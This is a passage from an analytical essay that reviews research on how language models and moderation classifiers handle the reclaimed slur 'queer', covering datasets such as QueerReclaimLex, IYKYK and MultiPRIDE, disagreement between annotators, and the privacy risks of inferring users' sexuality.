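The much higher figures for outsiders mostly reflect how common harm was in their posts, rather than better understanding by the models. Because 82.4 per cent of those posts were harmful, a program that flagged all of them would get an F1 of 0.90, higher than any model in the table. F1 can be used to compare two prompts on the same labels, but not to compare results for in-group and outsiders' posts, because harm is five times as common in the outsiders' posts.

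Naming the author's group in the prompt did little to improve results on in-group posts, except with GPT-3.5. The worked examples helped more. For Llama 2, precision on in-group posts rose from 0.19 to 0.40, and by the same arithmetic the share of harmless posts that it flagged fell from about 70 per cent to about 22 per cent. Its F1 on outsiders' posts stayed high, so it was apparently distinguishing between the two kinds of author. GPT-3.5 seems to have become less likely to flag posts by either kind. With the examples, its recall on outsiders' posts was only 0.53, down from 0.80 when the prompt just named the author's group.

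### Posts that show who wrote them

The wording of some posts implies that the author belongs to the group being discussed. For example, one template says that not all members of the group can write code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". Both annotators agreed that 464 sentences implied an in-group author. No model got an F1 above 0.24 on these sentences with any prompt, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use such clues. This is the paper's most striking result, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

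Every recall figure for these sentences is a multiple of one fifteenth (0.93 is 14 out of 15, and 0.73 is 11 out of 15), so only about 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful. With so few harmful sentences, even a small number of false alarms lowers the F1 sharply. Mistral's F1 of 0.24 came from a recall of 0.33 and a precision of 0.19, which means it flagged about 26 sentences, 5 of them correctly, and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Many platforms would accept that rate of false alarms, but not missing 10 of the 15 harmful posts.

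GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt was far worse, flagging about 60 per cent of the 464 sentences, though it flagged five in six of the whole set. Llama 2 and Mistral also flagged a smaller share of the 464 than of the whole set. The models responded to the clues, or to something that tends to accompany them, but not nearly enough.

### Reacting to the word in the blank

Because the researchers had put eight different words into the same templates, they could measure how much a model's score depended on the word alone. They used a linear regression, which predicts each score from a baseline and an adjustment for the word in the blank:

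score = baseline + adjustment for the word + error

R² is the share of the variation in scores that this formula explains. It would be 1 if a model's scores depended only on the slur, and 0 if the choice of slur made no difference. R² was at most 0.05 for the annotators' labels and at least 0.19 for the chat models with the plain prompt. The chat models' R² fell as the prompts supplied more context. All three models gave their highest scores to the f-word and two slurs for transgender people.

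An R² of 0.19 is not very large, since other factors may account for up to four fifths of the variation. But the models' outputs clearly reflected a ranking of slurs that was mostly absent from the annotators' judgments.

The paper charts the models' average scores for each word but does not report separately how often the annotators found "queer" harmful, and its overall figures do not show that they treated "queer" like the other seven words. If they had called outsiders' posts harmful 60 per cent of the time when the word was "queer" and 86 per cent of the time otherwise, the overall rate would still be about 82 per cent and R² only about 0.05, because "queer" fills one blank in eight.

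The most serious limit on what QueerReclaimLex can show about "queer" is that the figure of 82.4 per cent is an average over several words, most of them harsher than "queer". An outsider who wishes for another queer coworker sounds friendly, but the same outsider would sound unpleasant using the f-word in that sentence.

The researchers made templates only from tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the false positive rates describe hard cases and would be much lower for an ordinary day's tweets. Non-binary people had written all the sentences, so the annotators had to imagine an outsider posting them. Only six annotators took part. The four who gave details about themselves were between 25 and 34 and identified with the word "queer". Older people, or people who dislike the word, might have judged differently.

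### Newer evidence, with other slurs

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of QueerReclaimLex with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies each leave something out.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) repeated the human half of the experiment with 300 posts containing the f-word, the n-word or the b-word. They asked members of the targeted groups whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, again under both assumptions about the author. The annotators often disagreed, but they tended to want fewer posts reported when they assumed an in-group author, except for the b-word. If they thought a post was derogatory, the author's assumed identity made little difference. The samples were too small for statistical significance, but the results are consistent with people weighing both speaker and use.

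The researchers then compared these answers with Perspective's scores by subtracting each post's score from the share of annotators who would report it and averaging the size of the differences. The average was 0.30 if the author belonged to the group and 0.22 if not, so Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for outsiders. Nearly all of the gap between the two averages came from the n-word, where the differences were 0.42 and 0.14. For the f-word, the only one of the three slurs aimed at LGBTQ people, they were 0.31 and 0.30, so Perspective fitted neither assumption well.

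Chance and Chang used the same posts to audit language models. One of their prompts defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume an in-group author. With this prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, but fell for Llama 3 and another general-purpose model. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only the two OpenAI systems did better, and only with the longer prompt. In their explanations, the models repeated phrases from the definitions whichever answer they gave.

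The longer prompt introduced both the definitions and the assumption about the author, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Chance and Chang never asked the models to assume the author was an outsider. Their audit appeared in November 2026, but most of the systems in it date from 2024.

Models from this year do much better on simple sentences. In September 2026, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*) ran four Chinese models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. The false positives about gay people were concentrated in reclaimed slurs and in words spelled like slurs, where a program that ignores speaker and use would be expected to fail. But Wang and Song did not vary the speaker, so they cannot show whether the models would have done better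 if told who was speaking.

### When models do know the speaker

One recent experiment did vary the speaker, but with jokes instead of slurs. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models to write jokes in which a person from one group made fun of a person from another, and then swapped the groups. All five refused more often when a straight person was to mock a gay person than the other way round. The gap was 25 to 45 percentage points for the models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. For Grok 4 it was 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

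The models take account of who is speaking to whom, as the view seems to require, but a second task makes this look less desirable. The researchers gave the models existing jokes that mentioned no group, so nothing in them changed with the speaker's identity, and asked whether the speaker meant well. They scored "malicious" as 1, "uncertain" as 0 and "benign" as −1. The score was between 0.27 and 0.77 higher when an able-bodied person told such a joke to a disabled person than when the disabled person told it to the able-bodied one.

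"Look at these queers" means something different when a friend says it, whereas a joke about orange juice means the same thing whoever tells it. The models seem to have learned to treat certain people as suspect, rather than that the meaning of certain words depends on who says them. If a platform told such a model that a user was straight, the model might begin to treat his notice about the queer film society as suspect.

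### Guessing who is gay

The main objection to this view is that platforms seldom know who is speaking. Many accounts are anonymous, and most people do not announce their sexuality in their profiles. Díaz and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and add that identity changes over time and depends on who a person is with, so it is unclear what a platform would record even if it could.

A platform could guess whether a speaker is LGBTQ+. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, did so for a contest on recognizing reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish tweets. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each tweet and its author's biography suggested "LGBTQ+ affiliation". The model labelled about 40 per cent of the tweets in each language as positive. They then trained a smaller model on these labels and built it into their classifier, but this did not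 improve the classifier's performance.

Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and the risk of stereotyping. They used the guesses only to train their system and published nothing about individuals, but the technique does not require this restraint. A company that made such guesses about all its users would have a list of people who are probably gay or transgender, including some who have told nobody. Police in countries where same-sex relations are a crime would obviously be interested in that list.

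The technique is also getting easier. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) cite research suggesting that language models are increasingly able to infer who wrote a text from a few word choices. They found that models changed their medical advice and salary recommendations in response to such clues. A moderation model may therefore infer things about the author without being asked to, and this may not help. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models the same sentences in African American English and standard American English, and 18 rated the African American version as more toxic. If a Black lesbian jokes with her friends, the model's guess about her race might hurt her more than its guess about her sexuality helps her.

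Many of the guesses would also be wrong. If 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are LGBTQ, a program that classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly will recognize 80 of the 100 but also label 180 of the other 900 as LGBTQ. More than two thirds of the people it labels LGBTQ will not be. The 20 it misses are likely to be those who least fit the pattern it looks for, such as a gay farmer who posts about tractors and has no rainbow flag in his profile. He would have to be more careful with the word than the LGBTQ users the program recognizes.

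People can also lie about belonging to a group, and bigots have a reason to do so if membership excuses a slur. Díaz and colleagues mention Rachel Dolezal, an American activist who presented herself as Black for years before her parents said that she was white. People who had worked with her believed her, and a moderation program would have far less information about a user than they had about her.

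### Judging a post without a dossier

These are good reasons not to guess anyone's sexuality, but they don't justify ignoring the speaker altogether, because a platform can often learn what it needs in less intrusive ways.

Sometimes a post contains enough evidence to suggest that its author belongs to the group. More than half of the 872 sentences in QueerReclaimLex implied an in-group author, and a program can use a phrase like "some of us" without looking anyone up. Meta's exception for slurs that people use about themselves depends on the same kind of evidence. Moderation can still fail, as when Meta removed the drag performer's video even though the word in the caption referred to the performer. But in that case Meta failed to use information that was in the post, which is easier to fix than not having the information.

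For the comment under the Pride photograph, the platform would need to know only whether the commenter is in the picture or is a friend of the people who are, not anyone's sexuality. Díaz and colleagues point to research in which programs could detect from a chat whether two people were on cooperative terms. This too involves watching people, but a record that two people are friends is much less dangerous than a record that a man is gay, and social networks already record friendships.

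Díaz and colleagues also recommend asking users directly about potentially offensive content. A platform could ask the person who wrote a flagged post whether they were quoting someone or joking with a friend, without asking about their identity. This puts some of the work on the people the system misjudged, but it seems better than asking them to prove that they are gay.

False claims about a speaker's identity do less damage if the judgement depends on how the word is used as well as who uses it. "Get out of our park, you queers" is abuse even if a gay man writes it, so a bigot gains nothing by pretending to be gay when he posts it. The pretence would help him only with ambiguous posts, where wrongly allowing the post does less harm.

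Chance and Chang suggest that platforms automate only decisions that do not depend on the speaker's identity, send the rest to human reviewers, and let the affected communities help write the policy. This works only if the platform also shows reviewers the conversation around a post, because a reviewer who sees only the text cannot tell who wrote it any better than a program can.

The speaker's identity matters almost every time someone uses the n-word, but with "queer" it matters mainly for reclaimed use and for insults between friends. A company that inferred the sexuality of all its users to moderate "queer" would be collecting highly sensitive information to settle a minority of cases.

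## The view that no single label is right

A member of a local LGBTQ group posts "Evening, queers" on the group's page. A 22-year-old student likes the post. A 70-year-old man, whom strangers once beat up while shouting the word, reports it. Both know who wrote the post and that he meant it kindly, so better information about the speaker or the use would not settle their disagreement.

Some researchers conclude that such a post has no single correct label. They argue that LGBTQ people disagree about the word because they differ in age, in where they grew up and in what has happened to them, and that a dataset with one answer per post discards what is most worth measuring. They want to keep each annotator's answer, known as disaggregated labels, instead of a majority verdict, an approach called perspectivism. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of software that detects sexism in Arabic,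 cites one of the findings behind this approach, that people judging whether one sentence follows from another keep disagreeing as more ratings are collected, and that noise alone cannot explain the disagreement.

Most hate speech datasets don't preserve disagreement between annotators. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counted 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority and nine that discard disputed texts. Seventy-eight give no information about who the annotators were, and only six report their sexual orientation. In most cases, then, nobody can check whether any LGBTQ people labelled the posts containing "queer", or whether they agreed with one another.

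### A hundred posts and six annotators

The most direct test of this view is the IYKYK study, in which Chance and colleagues asked members of the targeted groups about the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They gathered about 12,000 posts from Twitter and existing datasets, then chose 100 for each word that Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, which are networks of people who work in the field. The annotators had no training and were told to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community.

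Each annotator answered seven questions about every post. They first chose the kind of reclamation the post showed if its author belonged to the group: Jeshion's "pride" or "insular", or "neither". They then recorded whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was aimed at, and the context in which the author used it, such as a quotation or sarcasm, with an optional second context. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author was in-group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider.

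The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions about the f-word. The last two columns are calculated from the alphas and the paper's totals for each answer. They show roughly how often two annotators would disagree about a post, and how often they would disagree if they answered at random in the same proportions.

| Question about the f-word posts | Alpha | Pairs that disagree | Expected by chance |
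|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reclamation | 0.07 | 53% | 57% |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 36% | 49% |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 34% | 41% |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 37% | 49% |

The annotators agreed on Jeshion's categories hardly more often than they would have by chance. Across the three slurs, they agreed unanimously on the type of reclamation for only 3 to 7 per cent of posts, and in almost all of those everyone had chosen "neither". Merging "pride" and "insular" into one category raised the alpha for the f-word only to about 0.10.

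Comparing alpha across the last two rows can mislead. Alpha is higher for outsiders' posts, although pairs of annotators disagreed about them slightly more often. The annotators' answers were more evenly split on those posts, so chance alone would have produced more disagreement.

The annotators also treated "derogatory" and "should be reported" as different judgments. About 57 per cent of the answers called the f-word in the post derogatory, but only 29 per cent asked for the post to be reported if its author was in-group. In more than a quarter of the answers, therefore, annotators found the use derogatory but did not want an in-group author's post reported, a distinction that a dataset with a single "toxic" column cannot record.

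Perspective's scores matched these answers poorly, with an average distance of about 0.3 whichever author the annotators assumed. An appendix uses a related measure to show how much such figures depend on how researchers combine annotators' answers. For in-group authors, with the same posts, annotators and Perspective scores, the distance was 0.28 when one annotator's vote was enough to label a post hate speech and 0.69 when it took a majority.

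The paper gives inconsistent numbers of annotators. One passage gives nine for the f-word and six for the b-word, and another gives the reverse. The tables contain 600 answers to each question about 100 f-word posts, which fits six annotators for that word.

Chance and colleagues regard the disagreement as a sign of how a community negotiates meaning, not as error, but some of it probably was error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views who were that inconsistent would also disagree with each other about 25 per cent of the time. If the same rate applied to the f-word posts, it could account for most of the 34 per cent in the third row. Chance and colleagues report no test in which people labelled the same post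 twice, so the share of disagreement due to inconsistency is unknown. Disagreement also arose because some posts used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette", and because annotators often could not imagine a post as reclaimed, which made the first question hard to answer.

The seven interviews are better evidence that people really hold different views. Three were about the f-word. One interviewee, who is trans, did not reclaim the word and saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men, which made it out-group language, although the study had counted this person as a member of the group the word targets. Another found the English slur more "chic" than those in their native language, and thought harm depended on the speaker's intent rather than on any particular word.

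The interviewees repeatedly mention place and experience but say little about age. Two who had labelled the b-word remarked that older speakers mostly use it as an insult and younger ones are more likely to reclaim it, but they were only two people and were not talking about "queer".

### From the f-word to "queer"

The IYKYK study did not choose posts for containing "queer". The word appears in the instructions, next to "black", as an example of pride reclamation. The closest post was a playful one that repeated "gay" many times, mixed with made-up words based on the f-word and "queer". Perspective scored this post far higher than the annotators did.

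The alphas should not be applied to "queer", because the f-word is harsher and has no comparable everyday use in the names of film societies and university courses. Chance and colleagues found a different pattern of answers for each of the three slurs they studied, and they warn against treating reclaimed slurs as one category. Nearly all annotators would presumably agree that the film society's notice is harmless and that "Get out of our park, you queers" is abuse.

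The methodological warning that one member of a targeted group cannot represent the others still applies. For "queer", it matters most in reclaimed uses, which LGBTQ people are known to disagree about. Agreement is higher on less contentious language. In the SLAyiNG collection of LGBTQ slang, Veloso and colleagues report moderate to high agreement on what a term meant and whether an example was harmful.

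### Should LGBTQ people's labels be the standard?

Even if LGBTQ people disagree among themselves, their labels might still be better than other people's. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the two groups label comments differently. The researchers, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, had a contractor recruit three "specialised rater pools" of Americans: one LGBTQ, one African American, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had chosen a third of the comments because they mentioned LGBTQ people. All the raters were between 18 and 35, so the study doesn't show how older people would rate the comments.

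On average, LGBTQ and control raters called comments toxic at nearly the same rate. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 10 per cent of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6 per cent toxic. This difference is statistically significant, but few website operators would notice it.

The two pools differed much more on some comments than they did on average, and in both directions. On 12.5 per cent of the comments, their mean ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. Four fifths of the control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Every LGBTQ rater, but no control rater, called a comment toxic that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. A classifier trained on the control pool's labels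 would learn to repeat both mistakes.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on template sentences. Their results for "queer" are the closest thing to direct evidence that the choice of annotators changes how software treats the word. The BPSN AUC for "queer" was 0.90 with the LGBTQ raters' labels and 0.56 with the African American raters' labels, and the control pool's classifier fell in between. At 0.56, the classifier gives a harmless sentence containing the word a higher toxicity score than an abusive sentence without it almost half the time.

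Each figure comes from one classifier, and if few of the training comments contained "queer", a handful of ratings could explain much of the gap, so the figures are weak evidence that the African American raters disliked the word. On ordinary news comments labelled by a general crowd, the LGBTQ raters' classifier performed worst of the three, with an AUC of 0.869 against 0.903 for the control pool's, but these scores measure agreement with that crowd. Goyal and colleagues argue that benchmarks should report which model performs best and according to whom.

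In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) go further and propose in-group labels as the "gold standard". They took posts about eight groups from ToxiGen, added invented conversations to many of them, and collected six ratings for each of the resulting 6,822 items, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the items. Outsiders rated posts about LGBTQ people as more toxic than LGBTQ annotators did, the reverse of the small average difference that Goyal and colleagues found, so LGBTQ annotators are evidently not stricter or more lenient as a rule. The results probably differ because ToxiGen's statements are machine-written, while the comments in the earlier study came from news readers.

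To see which labels make the better classifier, Suvarna and colleagues trained the same Llama model three times and tested it on 669 items.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In-group | 75.2% |
| Majority of everyone | 74.9% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |

The first two rows differ by two items out of 669, and the first and third by about 19. The test also used in-group labels as the correct answers, which favoured the model trained on those labels. The result is a fair reason not to rely on outsiders alone, but a very weak one for excluding them.

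Two of the *ModelCitizens* researchers, Christina Chance and Saadia Gabriel, also worked on the IYKYK study, which argued nine months later that in-group labels are not enough. The two papers are compatible, because LGBTQ annotators may judge posts about LGBTQ people better than outsiders do and still disagree with one another. Agreement about those posts in *ModelCitizens* was low, with an alpha of 0.30, and Suvarna and colleagues concede that a group's average does not capture the range of individual views. *Beyond Consensus* warns of the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring what one person thinks from the average of a group they belong to.

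### Why annotators agreed more about QueerReclaimLex

The annotators of QueerReclaimLex, the test set of reclaimed slurs, agreed far more often. Dorn and colleagues report that pairs of annotators gave the same answer for 83 per cent of sentences if the author was in-group and 69.5 per cent if the author was an outsider. They report values of 0.80 and 0.60 respectively for Cohen's kappa, a measure related to alpha that is used for two annotators.

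These kappas look too high for the percentages. The annotators chose from three answers, and two people who gave those answers in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time. That limits an ordinary kappa for 83 per cent agreement to about 0.75. Dorn and colleagues may have counted near misses, such as "harmful" against "uncertain", as partial agreement. It is safer to compare how often pairs disagreed.

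| Supposed author | QueerReclaimLex | IYKYK, f-word |
|---|---|---|
| In-group | 17% | 34% |
| Outsider | 30.5% | 37% |

Both studies recruited through Queer in AI, so the difference in their results probably comes more from the task than from the annotators. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a written definition of harm, under which most offences count only if an outsider commits them. The two studies differ most on in-group cases, many of which this definition settles in advance. Chance and colleagues asked people what they personally wanted a moderation model to do. *Web(er) of Hate* uses an existing distinction between prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one interpretation, and descriptive guidelines, under which they give their own views. It finds a single label appropriate under prescriptive guidelines but counterproductive under descriptive ones.

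Other features of QueerReclaimLex will have raised agreement. Its sentences came from tweets that had seemed harmless to the researchers, whereas the f-word posts included plain abuse as well as jokes. Each template appeared eight times with different slurs, so an easy template could add as many as eight agreements to the total. If Dorn and colleagues calculated agreement after dropping the 88 most disputed sentences, that raised it further.

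A platform might well prefer the QueerReclaimLex method because it wants its moderators to apply a rule consistently. But the resulting figure measures how consistently a few people applied the rule, not whether LGBTQ people agree with it.

### Ways to learn from disagreement

The simplest way to train a classifier on disaggregated labels is to use soft labels. Suppose that four of ten LGBTQ annotators would remove "Evening, queers". A majority vote turns this into "harmless", exactly as if nobody had objected. A soft label records 0.4, and training then penalizes the classifier for any other prediction:

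loss = −[0.4 × log(p) + 0.6 × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the classifier's prediction, and the loss is lowest when p is 0.4. The classifier learns to estimate what share of people would object. But the estimate does not show who would object, and four objections from elderly gay men count the same as four from people who dislike gay men.

A second method is to train one model for each group of annotators, as Goyal and colleagues did. This shows where groups differ but treats each group as if it had one opinion. The third method is to model each annotator separately. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that works in four steps:

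1. It learns from a labelled dataset to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment.
2. The person running a website decides who should sit on a jury, for example six LGBTQ people and six others.
3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description and predicts their ratings.
4. It combines the predictions into a verdict and shows how the jurors split.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for a toxicity task, and their juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. When the system predicted individual jurors' ratings, its average error was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction.

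The share of non-binary people in the moderators' juries was 31.5 times their share in the dataset. This ratio reflects the moderators' priorities, but it reflects the makeup of the dataset even more. If the dataset contains only a few non-binary annotators, the system will select the same people repeatedly, and a jury that looks diverse may consist of predictions about how a handful of people would label a post they have never seen.

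More recent results suggest that predicting individuals' answers remains difficult. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 15 teams tried to predict disagreement in four datasets. The dataset closest to moderation contained online replies in nine languages, which 506 people had labelled as ironic or not. The best system's estimate of the share of people who would see irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that always predicted the most common pattern of answers. When predicting a particular person's answer, the best system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess.

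The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier answers greatly improved its predictions, while facts such as age and gender made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up system, which also showed a language model examples of each annotator's past answers, then added up its predictions to get soft labels. One team with an older and smaller model did benefit from knowing people's nationality and ethnicity. Overall, though, the contest supports the claim that group membership is a poor guide to one person's answers. The contest included no hate speech, and because every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, it does not show how well such systems would predict the answers of someone new.

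### A platform still has to decide

The obvious objection is that a moderator must either keep a post or remove it. A moderator who learns that 40 per cent of LGBTQ people would remove "Evening, queers" still has to decide, and a majority vote at least provides an answer.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, have a deeper objection. They argue that hate and offence differ. Offence is a personal reaction, so nobody can be wrong about whether a post offended them. Whether a post is hateful depends on a society's norms, for example on whether it repeats a stereotype, and people can be wrong about that. If researchers treat every label as an equally valid perspective, a homophobe's opinion of what counts as homophobia carries as much weight as a gay man's. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore want annotators to label hate and offence separately, and researchers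 to recruit people with experience of the prejudice in question.

Distinguishing hate from offence resolves much of the disagreement about "queer". The order to get out of the park is hateful even if no reader is upset, while "Evening, queers" is not hateful, even though it upset the 70-year-old man. But Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms are unclear in borderline cases, which include many reclaimed uses. The people who disagreed in the IYKYK study also had the relevant experience. Even after separating hate from offence, a platform still needs a policy on offence.

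Perspectivists can reply that some disagreements don't affect the decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, and finds that annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts. In 43 per cent of the disputed test posts, however, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". A platform can ignore those disputes if it removes both kinds of post, but not if it removes only hate speech.

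Where the disagreement does matter, Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote is also a decision about whose opinion counts, though one that nobody had to defend. Keeping the individual answers lets a platform make that decision openly. Suppose it believes that removing a post does three times as much harm to each person who wanted it kept as leaving it up does to each person who wanted it gone. If q is the share who want it gone, the platform should remove the post only when

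q × 1 > (1 − q) × 3

which means when q is above 0.75. At 0.4, "Evening, queers" stays up. Someone who thinks that three is the wrong number, or that the annotators were the wrong people, can now say so. With a majority label the threshold is always one half, and the number of people who objected is lost.

This reply answers the objection but does not help the man who reported the post. An interviewee in the IYKYK study worried about this kind of case, asking whether removing a word to spare one person is worth the harm to others who use it. Platforms could let each user decide what to see, and Chance and colleagues describe a trend towards such filters. They also warn that filters shift the work from companies to users. A participant in earlier research they cite objected that a filter for the n-word would be a problem for African Americans who use it in a reclaimed way. A filter for "queer"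 would hide both the greeting and the film society's notice from the man of 70, unless the software could tell the two uses apart.

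## Whether software can tell the uses apart

A program can flag every post that contains "queer" without telling its uses apart. The other three views are practical only to the extent that software can separate insults from identity use and, if the speaker matters, recognize reclaimed use.

### Fifteen sentences with "queer"

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an early test, sorts 3,728 sentences that researchers wrote for the purpose into 29 groups, each of which tests one ability. One group consists of 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, 15 of them with "queer". The researchers tested two versions of BERT and two commercial moderation services, Google's Perspective and SiftNinja. The four classified between 18.5 and 39.5 per cent of the 81 sentences correctly, less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

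The two versions of BERT had the same design but different training tweets. The first got none of the 15 sentences with "queer" right, and the second got 11, so the choice of training data could greatly affect performance on this word. It barely helped with the f-word, where the first version got none of 32 sentences right and the second got two.

Another group of test sentences uses harmless words that look like slurs, as in "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." Perspective and the two versions of BERT got 63 to 70 per cent of these right, and SiftNinja got 33 per cent.

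Fifteen sentences are very few, and they are easy. Röttger and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label. They warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general. This warning matters more now that models, such as those Wang and Song tested, do well on the whole set. Posts that people wrote for each other are a harder test.

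### The MultiPRIDE contest

The largest such test is MultiPRIDE, the contest that Tedeschini and Fasulo entered with their guesses about users' sexuality. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) ran it for a meeting on language software in Bari in February 2026 and describe it in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. They gathered 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022 in Italian, Spanish and English. The English posts, originally from Twitter and Reddit, came from the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset, which Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky (2024) presented in *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language*, a paper on reducing false positives.

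The organizers recruited 165 native speakers and tried to balance them by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ. Five people read each post and answered yes or no to whether the LGBTQ-related terms in it were "used in a reclaimed way". The majority answer became the label. Nineteen teams trained their systems on 60 per cent of the posts, with their labels, and submitted answers for the rest.

The table shows the results for systems that saw only the text. The last two rows follow from the winners' published precision and recall.

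| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotators' agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| Organizers' baseline, macro-F1 | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Best system, macro-F1 | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Reclaimed test posts that the best system found | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |
| Other posts that it wrongly called reclaimed | 15 | 28 | 45 |

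The Italian result is less impressive than it looks, because particular words are enough to classify many of the posts. In the test set, a playful respelling of one slur for gay men, with two letters swapped, occurs only in reclaimed posts. "Trans" occurs in 456 test posts, and 451 of them are not reclaimed. A program can learn these associations without working out who is insulting whom.

*MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) describes a system that counts words and short strings of letters, gives rarer ones more weight, and combines the counts using logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models. It scored 0.896 and came second, 0.002 behind the winner. When Crescenzi and colleagues gave it similar posts from an Italian hate speech collection as extra examples, its score fell to 0.831, and the share of reclaimed posts it found fell from 81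 to 70 per cent. They think the collection contained so many hostile slurs that it pushed the system towards "not reclaimed". If they are right, a company can't expect a program to learn what reclaimed use looks like from an archive of removed abuse.

Counting words does not identify reclaimed uses in English. Visconti and Manzi (2026), in *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE*, found that the six most frequent words were the same in reclaimed posts as in the others, including the f-word, "gay" and "queer". Their logistic regression model classified every English post as "not reclaimed".

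### The system that won in English

The English winner came from the firm Avahi and Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute. Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE*, combined a hand-made store of knowledge about slurs with a chat model. Their system handles each post in four steps:

1. It looks for known slurs in a "knowledge graph", a network that links words such as "queer" to the settings where people use them, for example Pride events or abuse.
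2. It counts friendly signs, such as "love", "community" and rainbow flags, and hostile ones, such as "hate", "homophobia" and "discrimination".
3. It turns the post into a vector and finds the three training posts whose vectors are closest, together with their labels.
4. It sends all this to a Claude Haiku model with a definition of reclaimed language, and asks for a label, a confidence score and a short reason.

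The paper calls the model Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the identifier it gives belongs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024.

The second step seems badly designed because it counts the word "homophobia" as a sign of hostility, and people who object to homophobia have to use that word. But Claude makes the final decision and may ignore the count. Alcántara and colleagues did not report results with any of the components removed, so we can't tell whether the network, the examples or Claude was responsible for winning the contest.

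The winning system labeled 67 of the 685 English test posts as reclaimed, and 22 of those labels were correct. Visconti and Manzi's system, which came second with a score of 0.633, also labeled 67 posts as reclaimed, and 21 of those labels were correct, so one post decided first place in English.

The winning system labelled 88 per cent of the English posts correctly, while a program that labelled every post "not reclaimed" would have scored 91 per cent. The winning system's average confidence was 0.89, close to its accuracy, but both figures mostly reflect the easy majority of posts. When it labelled a post "reclaimed", it was wrong two times out of three.

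HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, describe the system that came last in English. They tripled their training data by machine translation and trained their model on one reclaimed post for every three others, so that it would not neglect the rarer kind. In the lower-scoring of their two runs, the model found 38 of the 59 reclaimed posts, far more than the winner did, but it also wrongly labelled 336 other posts as reclaimed.

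### Would five other people have agreed?

Poor software is only part of the explanation for the English scores, since the annotators hardly agreed about what the software was supposed to find. An alpha of 0.155 is close to the level of chance. A majority of five people is more reliable than one person, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

reliability of five = 5 × alpha / (1 + 4 × alpha)

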